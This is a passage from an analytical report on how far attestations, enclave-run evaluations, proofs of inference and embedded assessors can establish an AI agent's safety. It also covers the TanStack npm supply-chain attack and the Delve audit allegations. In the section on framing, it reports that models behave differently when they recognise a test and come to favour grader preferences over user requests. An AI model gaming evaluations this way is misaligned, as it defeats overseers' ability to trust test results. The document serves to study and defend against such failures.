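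Attestation can also mislead a client even when no enclave has been broken. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarizes research in which a client could verify a legitimate server and still encrypt its data to a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

Physical attacks matter more for audits of agents than for the usual purpose of enclaves, protecting a customer's data from a cloud company. In an audit, the firm that runs the agent is the party under suspicion. If it owns the server, it can open the case and work on the hardware for as long as it likes. Birkholz and colleagues note that a verifier may reasonably trust a device on its own premises but not the same device in someone else's possession, which is the client's situation when the firm holds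 the server.

Renting the enclave from a cloud company would keep the firm away from the hardware. The client would then have to trust the cloud company, which controls the machine but probably has less interest in the outcome. Storing the original quotes as well as the verifier's results would also help. If researchers disclose a flaw in September, an auditor can identify which March quotes came from affected machines, although not whether anyone had exploited the flaw.

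### Proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof of inference can be checked without trusting the chip maker. The provider publishes a commitment to a model's weights, which is a short value that, like a hash, is tied to those exact weights. It can then prove that the committed model produced a given text from a given prompt, and a verifier can check the proof without having the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money, which such a proof would expose.

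Proofs still take a lot of computing time, though much less than they used to. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier system that took close to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. Anthropic's FlashProve has an overhead of 70 to 95 times, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving a request of 4,096 tokens (word fragments) on a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on a single GPU. Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and one of this length costs about 6.4 cents.

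These proofs establish less than they might seem to. FlashProve hides the weights, but a proof under its default policy checks only one token, according to Solberg, whose system competes with it. Sable's proofs cover the whole reply, but about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights, so they suit only models whose weights are already public. Both systems also run their proofs on a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary floating-point results vary with the hardware and software. Sable's version picks the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions, so the provider has to serve that version for the proof to apply to what the customer received.

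*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids the substitute by checking random samples of the model's normal computation. At the default settings, however, a provider could do just under half of the computation incorrectly and still pass. The method also does not cover whether what outside tools return is true.

For the press email, a proof could show that a specific model wrote the tool call with the press address when given a specific prompt. It would not show where the prompt came from, whether the harness passed the call on unchanged, or whether anybody approved it. A provider that has kept the inputs and outputs can produce a proof later, so nobody would have to pay for one at every step. Proving the disputed call might cost a few cents, as long as the provider had committed to the model before March and was already serving the version it can prove.

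## What can an attestation say about an agent's evaluation?

Suppose the firm in the March case had tested its agent before letting it send email, and had given the client a signed statement that "doc-agent 2.4.1 completed 300 test tasks and never emailed anyone outside the approved list". The client could take this to mean four things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Statement | Evidence that bears on it | What could still be wrong |
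|---|---|---|
| The firm ran the test | A record from someone other than the firm, such as an enclave's attestation or an outside assessor's report | The firm may have scored the runs incorrectly |
| An outsider can recompute the score | The inputs, outputs and scoring code, with their versions | The runs may be a favorable selection |
| The firm reported every planned run | A list of runs that the firm committed to before the first one | The firm may have run other tests that it never listed |
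| The score predicts what the agent will do in deployment | Test tasks that resemble the real work, comparisons with trivial methods, and records from deployment | The agent may behave differently during tests |

### Recomputing a score

*ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) proposes a format for test records that lets an outsider recompute a score (sufficiency) and notice missing runs (coverage). Its examples come from a simulated hotel market in which a language model sells rooms to simulated buyers. Earlier experiments in this market tested guardrails, which are rules about what the seller may learn and how it may behave.

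To define sufficiency, let τ be a complete run, c(τ) the true value of some claim about it, and φ_E(τ) the part of the run that the evidence E retains. Then E is sufficient for c exactly when, for all possible runs τ₁ and τ₂:

φ_E(τ₁) = φ_E(τ₂) ⇒ c(τ₁) = c(τ₂)

If a claim can be true of one run and false of another that leaves the same evidence, Zhao's lemma applies and the verdict must be "undecidable".

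For example, the simulation defines a buyer's surplus as V − p − o, where V is what the room is worth to the buyer, p is the price, and o is what the buyer would gain by walking away. If a room sells for $150 to a buyer who values it at $180 and would gain $10 by walking away, the surplus is $20. If the buyer valued the room at $165, the surplus would be $5. A record of the room and the price is the same in both cases, so it is not enough to support a claim about surplus. Adding "surplus: $20" to the record would not help, because the evaluator may have miscalculated. Zhu and Chang don't let a verifier accept a reported figure in place of the evidence behind it.

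They separate four layers of evidence:

- Transport integrity: the exact bytes, sequence numbers, chain links and signatures, which reveal changes to records that already exist.
- Semantic evidence: whatever the verifier needs to recompute a claim, such as the buyer's private values, the offers, the costs and the scoring code.
- Experiment coverage: the link between the records and a list of planned runs.
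- External truth: facts that the system can't establish, such as whether a simulated buyer resembles a real person.

The list of planned runs is part of a manifest, which the evaluator signs before testing begins. The manifest also fixes the retry rules, which details may differ between experimental groups, and the statistical analysis, including its thresholds. This makes it harder for the evaluator to choose a flattering analysis after seeing the results. For each claim, the verifier returns "pass", "invalid" or "inconclusive", much like Zhao's three verdicts.

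### What the verifier found in old records

Zhu and Chang first tried the verifier on 1,392 records from six earlier experiments. They had to reconstruct the manifests afterwards, so they could use these records to test recomputation but not coverage. In 600 of the records, a script had played the seller, and the verifier reproduced every step from the script's policy to the final figures. The other 792 came from experiments with language models. For these, the verifier started from the recorded offers, since calling a model again might produce different text, and all 792 matched.

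The verifier also agreed with all five verdicts that the researchers had previously reached by hand. This is weak evidence of accuracy because, as they point out, with so few verdicts, a program that always gave the same answer for each kind of claim could also have matched them all.

Two of the verdicts show why recomputing a score isn't enough, because the accounting passed in both experiments. In the original experiment, the seller without guardrails offered complete packages, while the seller with guardrails offered a basic room with optional extras. Any difference between them could have come from the format of the offers, so the verifier marked the comparison invalid. In a later experiment, the estimated improvement from guardrails was 37.6, with a 95% interval from −34.2 to 109.3, so the verifier returned "inconclusive".

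The researchers then asked how many of twelve claims each kind of evidence could settle. Eight were about single transactions (for example, how much profit the seller made), and four were about a whole experiment.

| Evidence kept | Claims it determines |
|---|---|
| Final figures only | 0 of 12 |
| Transcript and outcome | 0 of 12 |
| Generic signed receipt | 0 of 12 |
| Transaction receipt, with the private evidence opened | 6 of 12 |
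| Full ClaimReceipt evidence | 12 of 12 |

The researchers designed the full record to include everything on their own list of what each claim depends on, so its 12 out of 12 was guaranteed. The zeros also reflect a strict standard, because even confirming that a sale went through requires the verifier to recompute the buyer's decision from the buyer's private values. Someone willing to accept the recorded decision could confirm the sale from a transcript. But no transcript of the offers would show the buyer's surplus, and signing the transcript doesn't add the missing values. Similarly, the client couldn't check the firm's score without the approved list, even if the firm signed transcripts of all 300 of its tests.

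### Noticing a missing run

To test coverage, Zhu and Chang ran a new experiment with 30 planned transactions, in which 15 buyers each met one seller with guardrails and one without. Before the model produced any output, they signed the manifest, had an outside service timestamp its hash, and issued a numbered ticket for each planned run. Each run had to end in a signed receipt, even if the buyer rejected the offer.

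The coverage check passed with all 30 receipts. The researchers then withheld the last one. The other 29 still formed a valid hash chain, because cutting entries off the end of a log does not break the chain. But the verifier required 30 receipts, so it returned "inconclusive" for coverage and did not support even a simple description of the results. The check that both groups had followed the same protocol still passed.

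In another test, the researchers supplied all the receipts but withheld the buyers' private data. The coverage check passed, and all eight claims about single transactions became inconclusive, as the researchers had predicted in writing. Keeping these records added only 0.021% to the time the model took and needed 9.9 KB per transaction.

"Inconclusive" seems like the right verdict for a missing receipt, since the evaluator may have hidden a failure or lost a file. However, a careless evaluator then gets the same verdict as a dishonest one.

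The main weakness of the experiment is that one operator held every key, even though there were separate keys for signing the manifest, issuing tickets and opening the private data. The test therefore shows that the software detects a missing receipt, but not that it would catch an operator who wanted to cheat. The operator could also run tests without issuing tickets, and no receipt would reveal that. The evidence also comes from a single simulated market and mostly from one family of models.

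The specification may be unclear. Zhu and Chang gave it to a language model as an outside reader and compared the model's answers on 11 planted faults with the verifier's. The first attempt produced no usable result because the model ran out of space before answering. In a second attempt, which departed from the plan they had fixed in advance, only 3 of the 11 answers matched. The most common problem was that the specification never stated whether a fault happened before or after the evaluator committed to the records. One model's mistakes aren't enough to determine whether the text or the reader was at fault, but a client who misunderstands what "pass" means could be misled by a correct verdict.

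### What 300 clean runs establish

Suppose the client is satisfied that the firm ran all 300 tests and that none failed. If the agent's true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For *n* = 300, this gives 0.99%. (A common approximation is 3/*n*.) So 300 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 1%, or about 100 forbidden emails in every 10,000. The firm would need about 3,000 clean runs to lower the bound to 0.1%.

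The bound applies only to the version of the agent that the firm tested, and to tasks drawn the same way as the test tasks. It wouldn't cover version 2.4.2, or version 2.4.1 with a new email tool. It also wouldn't cover an attacker who searches for the one document that makes the agent misbehave, because the attacker isn't picking documents at random.

The runs must also be independent. If the firm ran 30 tasks ten times each, and the agent nearly always gets the same result on a given task, the repetitions add almost no information. The firm then has about 30 independent observations, and the upper bound rises to 9.5%. Zhu and Chang avoid this mistake by averaging the repeated runs for each buyer before comparing buyers.

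Unreported tests can make the bound meaningless. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If the firm ran twenty such series, it would have a 63% chance of getting at least one without a failure, and could show the client only that one. Even if it had signed a separate manifest before each series, it could publish only the one for the successful series. To rule this out, the client would need to know about every manifest the firm had signed, for example from an independent register that the firm had agreed to use for all its tests.

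### A reproducible score that means little

Zhao examines six common claims, including "Our evaluation shows the agent catches over-privilege". An agent is over-privileged if its configuration allows it to do more than its task requires. Before anyone relies on such a claim, Zhao asks for the name and version of whatever was tested, a comparison with a trivial method on each data source, and pinned software versions so that others can repeat the test.

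The worked example uses *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the same lead author. It contains 1,187 agent configurations from six sources and scores methods for finding unnecessary capabilities in them. Zhao reran part of the benchmark and reproduced its output byte for byte, which suggests that an outsider could recompute the scores.

The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R). Precision is the share of flagged capabilities that are unnecessary, and recall is the share of unnecessary capabilities that the method flags. A perfect score is 1. A scanner that combines five simple rules gets 0.654 on the pooled data, only slightly better than the 0.601 for a rule that flags every capability. Flagging everything gives a recall of 1 and an F1 of 2P/(1 + P), so a score of 0.601 means that about 43% of the capabilities in the pool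 were unnecessary.

The pooled figure also hides large differences between sources:

| Source | Flag everything | Combined scanner | How the researchers labeled the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| crewai | 0.388 | 0.448 | Judgments by language models |
| n8n | 0.154 | 0.411 | Judgments by language models |
| mcp | 0.654 | 0.644 | Judgments by language models |
| injecagent | 0.750 | 0.961 | Relabeling from a list of roles and tools |
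| sweagent | 0.574 | 0.570 | Capabilities the agent did not use in a run |
| synthetic | 0.763 | 0.842 | Unnecessary capabilities added on purpose |
| All sources | 0.601 | 0.654 | Mixed |

On two sources, the scanner does slightly worse than a rule that flags everything. Its lowest score, 0.411 on n8n, is arguably its best result because it improves most on that rule there.

Its highest score, 0.961 on injecagent, is the least informative, because the capability that the task needs comes first in every configuration from that source. A rule that looks only at the order therefore finds all 510 unnecessary capabilities with no false alarms. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a score on this source measures how the data was assembled.

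The labels can mislead in other ways. For sweagent, a capability counts as unnecessary if the agent didn't use it in one recorded run, but the agent might need it in another. For the sources labeled by language models, a capability counts as unnecessary only if two models agreed on that label. Either of those models would automatically have perfect recall if tested on these labels, so the researchers scored a different model.

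The choice of comparison can determine whether a method appears to help. In another part of the benchmark, methods try to distinguish failed coding runs from successful ones, with a score of 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Adding information about how the steps depend on one another raised the score by 0.147 when the researchers made a simple adjustment for run length, but lowered it by 0.005 when they made a more flexible one. A vendor could truthfully attest to the first result without mentioning the second.

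### Behavior that changes with the framing

Even a well-built test shows only how an agent behaves under test conditions, and small changes to those conditions can matter. In one of the hotel experiments that Zhu and Chang checked, the seller earned an average profit of 57.5 with the standard prompt, 25.8 with a prompt that stressed compliance, and 33.8 with a prompt that pressed it to make money. These averages are rough because there were only 36 transactions, but it would be hard to guess from the wording that pressing the seller to make money might lower its profit. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, adding one sentence to the prompt had a larger effect.

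An agent may also behave differently if it recognizes a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI in which models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affected their behavior. Other joint work found that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favor what a grader prefers over what the user asked for. If the firm's agent can recognize the 300 tasks as tests, the 1% bound describes only how often it fails when it recognizes a test. It may fail more often at other times, and more test runs of the same kind wouldn't reveal this.

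The firm could reduce the problem by building its tests from real folders and requests and using the same prompts as in deployment. It could also compare the test results with what happened later. If the agent sent no forbidden emails in 300 tests but the mail gateway logged five in the agent's first 200 real tasks, the client should trust the gateway's log over the test results.

### Running the test inside an enclave

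A client may doubt that the firm ran the test at all, or that it used the model it now sells. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, run the whole evaluation inside an enclave:

1. The auditor sends encrypted test code and test data to the enclave, and the provider sends the encrypted model. Neither sees what the other sent.
2. The enclave runs the test and produces one overall result.
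3. It signs an attestation that links the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the data, and publishes it in a public log.
4. When a customer later uses the model in another enclave, that enclave checks the model's hash and signs a statement linking the customer's prompt and the response to the test result.

This is good evidence that the test took place and that the customer is using the model that was tested. Keeping the questions secret also makes it harder for the provider to train the model on them. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes an attestation that also covers the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. This seems valuable because prompts can greatly affect a model's behavior.

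The prototype processed 1.84 tokens per second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens per second and $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues attribute much of this gap to having to run the model without a graphics processor, and expect an enclave with one to cost as little as five times as much as normal use.

Only a compressed version of the model fit in the enclave. It answered 51.4% of the questions in a general knowledge test correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version. The protocol lets a provider test the compressed version and sell the full one, with an attestation that the compressed version came from the full one, but the two may still behave differently.

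The tests were also single questions, but an agent needs something to act on, such as a mailbox. If the simulated mailbox runs outside the enclave, the firm could tamper with it. A provider could probably also repeat a test and block the enclave from publishing the bad results, so the client would still need a list of planned runs.

Cryptographic proofs could replace trust in the hardware. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues described them as orders of magnitude slower, but they have since become much cheaper. Solberg reports a price of about 6.4 cents for a long request with Sable. At that price, it would cost about $960 to prove 300 agent runs with 50 model calls each. Those 15,000 proofs would be uncomfortably close to the roughly 20,000 that would leak a secret model's weights. The proofs would cover only what the model wrote, so the client would need other evidence for the simulated mailbox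 and the scoring.

### Sending assessors into the company

Assessors can answer some questions about an evaluation only from inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three weaknesses of testing only the finished model. The model may recognize the test, some of the worst risks may arise while the company is still using the model internally, and many risks depend on the company's procedures and controls. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside assessors work on their premises, but on different terms.

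Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, now have access much like an employee's. The company says it can't publish all the relevant evidence itself because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require METR to remove some sensitive findings.

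METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic exercised its right to redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

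The chair of a British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused to supply the full report or the missing information, and accepted "that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". In Zhu and Chang's terms, the published evidence is not sufficient for the conclusions, because the same redacted report could have come from strong or weak evidence. The interpretation isn't trivial either. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, so an outsider can decide to trust METR's judgment but can't repeat it.

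Redactions don't always remove so much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, stated that nobody had redacted anything important to its conclusions, except where noted. An assessor who has seen the full text can also judge the redactions for the public. METR's (2026) review of one of Anthropic's risk reports considered, among other things, how much the company had removed and whether its stated reasons were convincing.

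METR has also published conclusions that Anthropic might not have liked. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Some assessments depend on company statements that outsiders can't see. For an earlier review, METR (2025) had Anthropic complete a checklist to confirm assumptions important to the argument, but could not publish the answers. A client who relies on such a review is partly relying on Anthropic's unpublished answers.

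OpenAI's agreements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks OpenAI has not kept the promise.

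Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms in detail:

- For six weeks from early December, its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read their raw reasoning.
- They can review selected alignment evaluations, many transcripts, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe.
- OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access.
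- OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information.
- Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete report.

Transluce accepts no payment for the work and can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also report which access requests OpenAI refused. Apollo Research, which will have six people at OpenAI for four months, negotiated a similar right to explain the conditions and limits of its work.

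These terms determine what each report can attest to. If Transluce finds that the evaluations it reviewed were sound, that finding won't extend to evaluations it didn't see, and a list of refused requests would show readers only the gaps that Transluce knew to ask about. The ban on publishing results about internal models is more limiting, because the public report will omit those results whether the models behaved well or badly. Only the board's committee will be able to tell which was the case, so readers can't treat a lack of bad news as good news.

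## How do attestation systems come to claim more than was checked?

An over-claim is a statement, or a reading of one, that goes beyond what somebody checked. For example, a client over-claims by concluding that OpenAI's internal models behaved well because Transluce's public report contains nothing about them, since nobody signed a claim that they did. Checking the signature doesn't reveal an over-claim, but it often helps to ask at which step somebody added the extra meaning.

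Suppose an assessor opens the configuration of doc-agent 2.4.1 on 2 March and finds that the approval step for email is switched on. The assessor checks nothing else. This finding can grow in four ways:

- The issuer overstates it. The assessor signs "a person approved every external email", although a configuration contains no emails and no approvals.
- A product or badge drops the scope. The assessor signs an accurate statement, but an online marketplace reduces it to a green tick and the words "human-approved".
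- The reader infers more. The marketplace prints the whole statement, and a client concludes that the approvers read the attachments.
- The statement outlives the thing checked. On 20 March the firm installs version 2.4.2, which skips approval for known addresses, and leaves the old statement on its website.

An auditor can trace the problem by comparing the evidence with the statement, the statement with the badge, and the badge with the client's decision, then checking which version the client is using. The assessor's statement is false only if it doesn't match the evidence. Small additions can build on each other, so that "the approval step was on" becomes "human-approved" and then "safe to use with client files". Careful readers make such additions too. For example, the models in Dai and colleagues' study overestimated how much of their evidence was corroborated.

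### Valid attestations on malicious packages

On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages belonging to TanStack, which maintains popular JavaScript libraries. The packages carried valid attestations of where they came from. traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces the account that TanStack's Tanner Linsley published the same day. SLSA, the project that develops the framework for build attestations, later analyzed why the attestations had not helped.

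TanStack releases its packages through GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's scripts, or "workflows", on GitHub's machines. When the release workflow runs, GitHub can give it a short-lived token. The package registry, npm, accepts the token as proof of which workflow is publishing. The attack had three stages:

1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code. A workflow that measures package size ran the proposed code automatically, before any maintainer had approved it.
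2. That code put malicious files into a cache of downloaded components that the release workflow also used. The attacker then emptied and closed the proposal, but the files stayed in the cache.
3. Almost eight hours later, a maintainer accepted somebody else's harmless change, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the cache, and the malicious code took the token from the machine's memory and published directly to npm.

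Anyone who installed one of these packages ran a program that stole passwords and keys and tried to infect other packages the victim maintained. The program eventually infected more than 170 packages, according to SLSA.

The attestations listed a GitHub machine as the builder, TanStack's repository as the source, and the release workflow as the process. This was all correct, because the attacker's code was running inside that workflow. But the attestations didn't cover whether TanStack's maintainers had intended to release these packages, or what the packages would do. Runtime Verification, a company that sells software checking, describes the usual mistake as assuming that "it came from the real publisher" implies "it does what it claims".

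Even the claim that "the release workflow published this" can mislead. The workflow's own publishing step never ran, because the tests before it had failed, and GitHub recorded both runs as failures. SLSA says that an alert for packages published during failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes, but the usual tools for checking attestations don't check whether a run failed. Such an alert would not have caught an attacker who kept the tests working. Linsley considers the failed tests lucky and thinks such an attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. TanStack had no alert of its own, and an outside researcher reported the packages about half an hour after the first ones appeared.

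The permission to publish was also much broader than a grant under the firm's email policy, P-7, which requires each grant to name the recipient and the attachment. Once a project has linked a workflow to npm, any code in that workflow can get a token and publish without anyone reviewing the release. If npm had required a maintainer to approve each package by its hash, the stolen token alone would not have been enough to publish.

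The attacker had also entered "claude" as the author of the malicious code, with an invented address unconnected to Anthropic's model. Anyone can type any name into the author field, so an investigator who trusted it would have blamed an AI agent.

### Why "Level 3" was wrong

Some reports made the attestations sound stronger than they were. HeroDevs' *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), for example, described them as "valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance attestations". The signatures were valid, but an SLSA build level depends on the build platform, and npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2.

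| | Build Level 2 | Build Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the build runs | On a hosted platform | On a hosted platform |
| Signing credentials | The build's own code may be able to reach them | The build's own code can't reach them |
| Other builds | May influence this one, for example through a shared cache | Can't influence this one |
| Whom the user has to trust | Every developer who can influence the build | The platform |

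A signature verifies the same way at either level, so to find the level, a user has to look up the builder named in the attestation and check which requirements that builder meets.

The SLSA project concludes that a Level 3 platform would have stopped this attack, because it would not have let one workflow poison another's cache. The project is judging its own framework, but Linsley treats the shared cache as necessary to the attack, which supports the conclusion.

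Level 3 would not have fixed the workflow that ran a stranger's code, and attackers can exploit the same mistake in other ways, such as stealing publishing credentials. It also would not have helped if a maintainer had accepted malicious code by mistake, because the platform would have correctly built that code into a package. GitHub's current route to Level 3 also requires projects to use a shared workflow, so users have to trust whoever controls it.

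An independent party could also rebuild the package from the same source on its own machines. TanStack's poisoned cache would not have affected that build. If the build is reproducible, meaning the same source always produces the same file, comparing the two packages would have revealed the difference. An independent rebuild serves roughly the same purpose for software as a second writer does for an agent's log.

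Claims about the aftermath of an attack need the same care. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reported that nobody had gained unauthorized access to customers' production systems. The company also hired the security firm Mandiant for an independent audit and gave it access to Grafana's logs. Mandiant's independence is a good reason to trust its reading of those logs, but it doesn't help detect access through any route the logs didn't cover.

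### False evidence, or a true report read too broadly?

TanStack's attestations were accurate. The dispute over Delve, a startup that helps companies pass security audits, is about whether the evidence was real. Delve's main product concerns SOC 2, a report in which an accounting firm gives its conclusions about a company's security controls.

In March 2026, an anonymous group called DeepDelver accused Delve of faking much of this work. The group says its members come from several of Delve's customers and that it used audit reports exposed through a publicly accessible spreadsheet. According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, the group found that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical, down to the same typo.

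In *Delve*, the group deepdelver (2026) alleges more than copied text. It says that Delve supplied minutes of board meetings that never took place, and that it drafted the auditors' conclusions before any independent review, for audit firms that simply signed them. It also says that Delve gave each customer a public "trust page" with a full list of security measures before the customer had done any work, and that the list did not change once the work was done. If so, a buyer could learn nothing about the customer from its page.

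Delve denies the allegations. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reports that Delve's founders called them a "coordinated smear campaign" that used fabricated claims and took data out of context. AIChief quotes the company as saying that it provides templates, as its competitors do, and that "draft templates are not the same as 'pre-filled evidence'". Delve also says that customers can choose their own auditor or one from its network of independent firms. Inc. reports that Delve attributes the similarities between reports to standard industry templates.

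Templates could explain a lot of shared wording, and even a shared typo, but not identical test results for companies with different systems or conclusions written before the tests. The auditors' working papers would therefore be better evidence than the number of matching reports, because they should show what each auditor examined and when.

Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, parted ways with it in the spring. According to Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of a 4 April TechCrunch report, Delve promised to remove substandard audit firms from its network and offer customers free re-audits. Karun Kaushik, a founder, said that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, an admission of poor work but not of fabrication. Inc. reports that several customers have announced moves to competitors, and WeMoral reports that a class action followed.

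The inspector general of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC OIG, 2026) describes a US court case involving letters that falsely certified a chief executive's data center at the highest possible rating. Five years later, the executive had an employee send the commission an updated letter with more misrepresentations. Under an agreement filed in January 2026, the executive must pay $1 million in restitution and a $500,000 penalty, and do 150 hours of community service.

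Reading an attestation carefully keeps people from assuming it claims more than it does, but it doesn't protect them from false evidence. A developer who studied TanStack's attestations would have found no claim that the packages were harmless. Studying the data center's letters, however, would have made a buyer more confident in a wrong conclusion. The buyer needs evidence that the audited party didn't supply, such as confirmation from the certifying body.

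The two problems can overlap. DeepDelver says that one customer's trust page listed both a vulnerability scan and a penetration test, in which testers try to break in, although the customer had done only the scan. If so, the real scan made the false claim of a penetration test look more plausible.

### Statements that go stale

A test result for version 2.4.1 stays true of that version, but it becomes weaker evidence about the agent in use whenever the firm changes the model, the prompt, a tool or the approval settings.

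The usual schedule for security audits is too slow for agents that are updated often. DeepDelver describes being "SOC 2 compliant" as basically having had an audit within the last year. A firm that updates its agent every two weeks releases 26 versions a year. If an assessor tests one of them, clients spend about 50 weeks using versions that nobody outside the firm has tested.

An expiry date only partly solves the problem. With a limit of 90 days, the assessor's statement of 2 March would still look current on 20 March, when the firm installed version 2.4.2. Linking the statement to a hash of the agent's software and settings would reveal that change immediately. But the hash stays the same if an outside tool changes, or if attackers find a new way to mislead the agent. A client therefore needs the hash, an expiry date, and some way to learn whether the issuer has withdrawn the statement.

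Renewing an out-of-date statement without repeating the check makes it overstate what was checked. An issuer who puts a new date on last year's finding makes it look recent without learning anything about the current agent.

### Who pays, and who reads the report

The audited company usually pays for the audit and can often choose the auditor. Suppose a clean report would bring a firm $100,000 in extra profit. A careful audit costs $30,000 and has an 80% chance of a clean result, and a careless one costs $10,000 and always gives a clean result. If buyers can't tell the two reports apart, the careful audit is worth $50,000 to the firm on average (0.8 × $100,000 − $30,000), while the careless one is worth $90,000.

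The firm then has a reason to choose a careful audit only if it expects a careless one to cost it more than $40,000 later. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the loss on discovery would have to exceed $400,000. The gap is smaller if a firm that fails the audit can fix the problem and try again, and careful audits do much of their good by leading firms to make such fixes. But the firm will still prefer the careless audit unless buyers value the careful one more or discovery is likely and expensive.

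DeepDelver's account of buying from Delve is consistent with this. The salespeople reportedly promised that SOC 2 would take 10 hours of work, not hundreds, and cut the price from $15,000 to $6,000 when the customer was ready to go to a competitor. The customer adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them, and it closed deals using the inaccurate trust page. These admissions make the account somewhat more credible because they reflect badly on the writer's own company, although an anonymous writer risks little by making them.

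The customer had doubts but was reassured because well-known companies also used Delve. If those companies reasoned the same way, a long customer list would be evidence of little besides good marketing.

Some of the people who rely on an audit may see only its label. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, at least one public company reportedly used a Delve report to describe itself as "SOC 2 Type II audited" in its SEC filings, where investors would see the label without the report. This one example doesn't show how often buyers read the reports. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may bear the liability, which would be a good reason to read the reports more closely.

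The same pressures favor broad claims about agents. An assessor who will sign only "the approval step was enabled when we checked on 2 March" has to compete with one who will sign "human-approved". The second is easier to sell, and most clients won't see what either assessor did. Letting clients choose the assessor would help, because they gain nothing from a flattering report. But they would also have to share the cost, or each might wait for another to pay.

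### When a weak attestation does more harm than good

Imperfect attestations still stop some attacks. Level 2 provenance didn't protect TanStack's users in May, but it does expose an impostor who registers a similar package, because the impostor can't produce an attestation from TanStack's repository. A signed statement can also be used later against whoever lied in it, as in the data center case. That can deter people from lying, though less so if the lie takes years to discover.

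Preparing for an audit can also improve security, even if the audit is poor. According to DeepDelver, each employee of one customer spent about half an hour securing a laptop and taking screenshots of its settings. Some of the laptops couldn't encrypt their disks, and Delve allegedly approved the company anyway, but the other laptops may well have become safer.

Attestations do harm mainly when people trust them and drop other precautions. Suppose that ten of a hundred agents have a broken approval step. A client's own test finds six of them, and an attestation scheme finds three. With only its own test, the client misses four broken agents. If it also uses the scheme, and the two miss faults independently, it misses about three (10 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 2.8). If it stops testing and relies on the scheme instead, it misses seven. In practice, using both probably helps less than this, because a fault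 that is hard for one test to find is often hard for the other.

An attestation can also lead a client to take bigger risks. Suppose it accompanies an improvement that halves the chance of a leak. If the client responds by giving the agent four times as many confidential files, the expected loss doubles.

In the TanStack case, neither SLSA nor Linsley describes anyone who skipped a check because of the attestations. The attestations failed to help, but there is little evidence that they made things worse. If the allegations against Delve are true, the harm from its reports is clearer, because buyers accepted them when they might otherwise have asked their own questions.

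A client can judge how much it relies on a badge by asking what it would do without it. If it would give the agent the same access and run the same tests, the badge is doing no harm. If it would run its own tests on the agent or withhold confidential files, the check behind the badge has to be at least as good as those precautions.

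## How can an attestation state its own limits?

A client can weigh a badge against its own precautions only if it knows what the issuer left unchecked, and the issuer is best placed to tell it. Toraman's draft format for receipts lists what a receipt does not establish and forbids implementers from suggesting otherwise. The draft has no official standing, since Toraman submitted it to the IETF as an individual and no working group has adopted it. The current version, from August 2026, expires in February 2027.

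### A narrow claim and its non-claims

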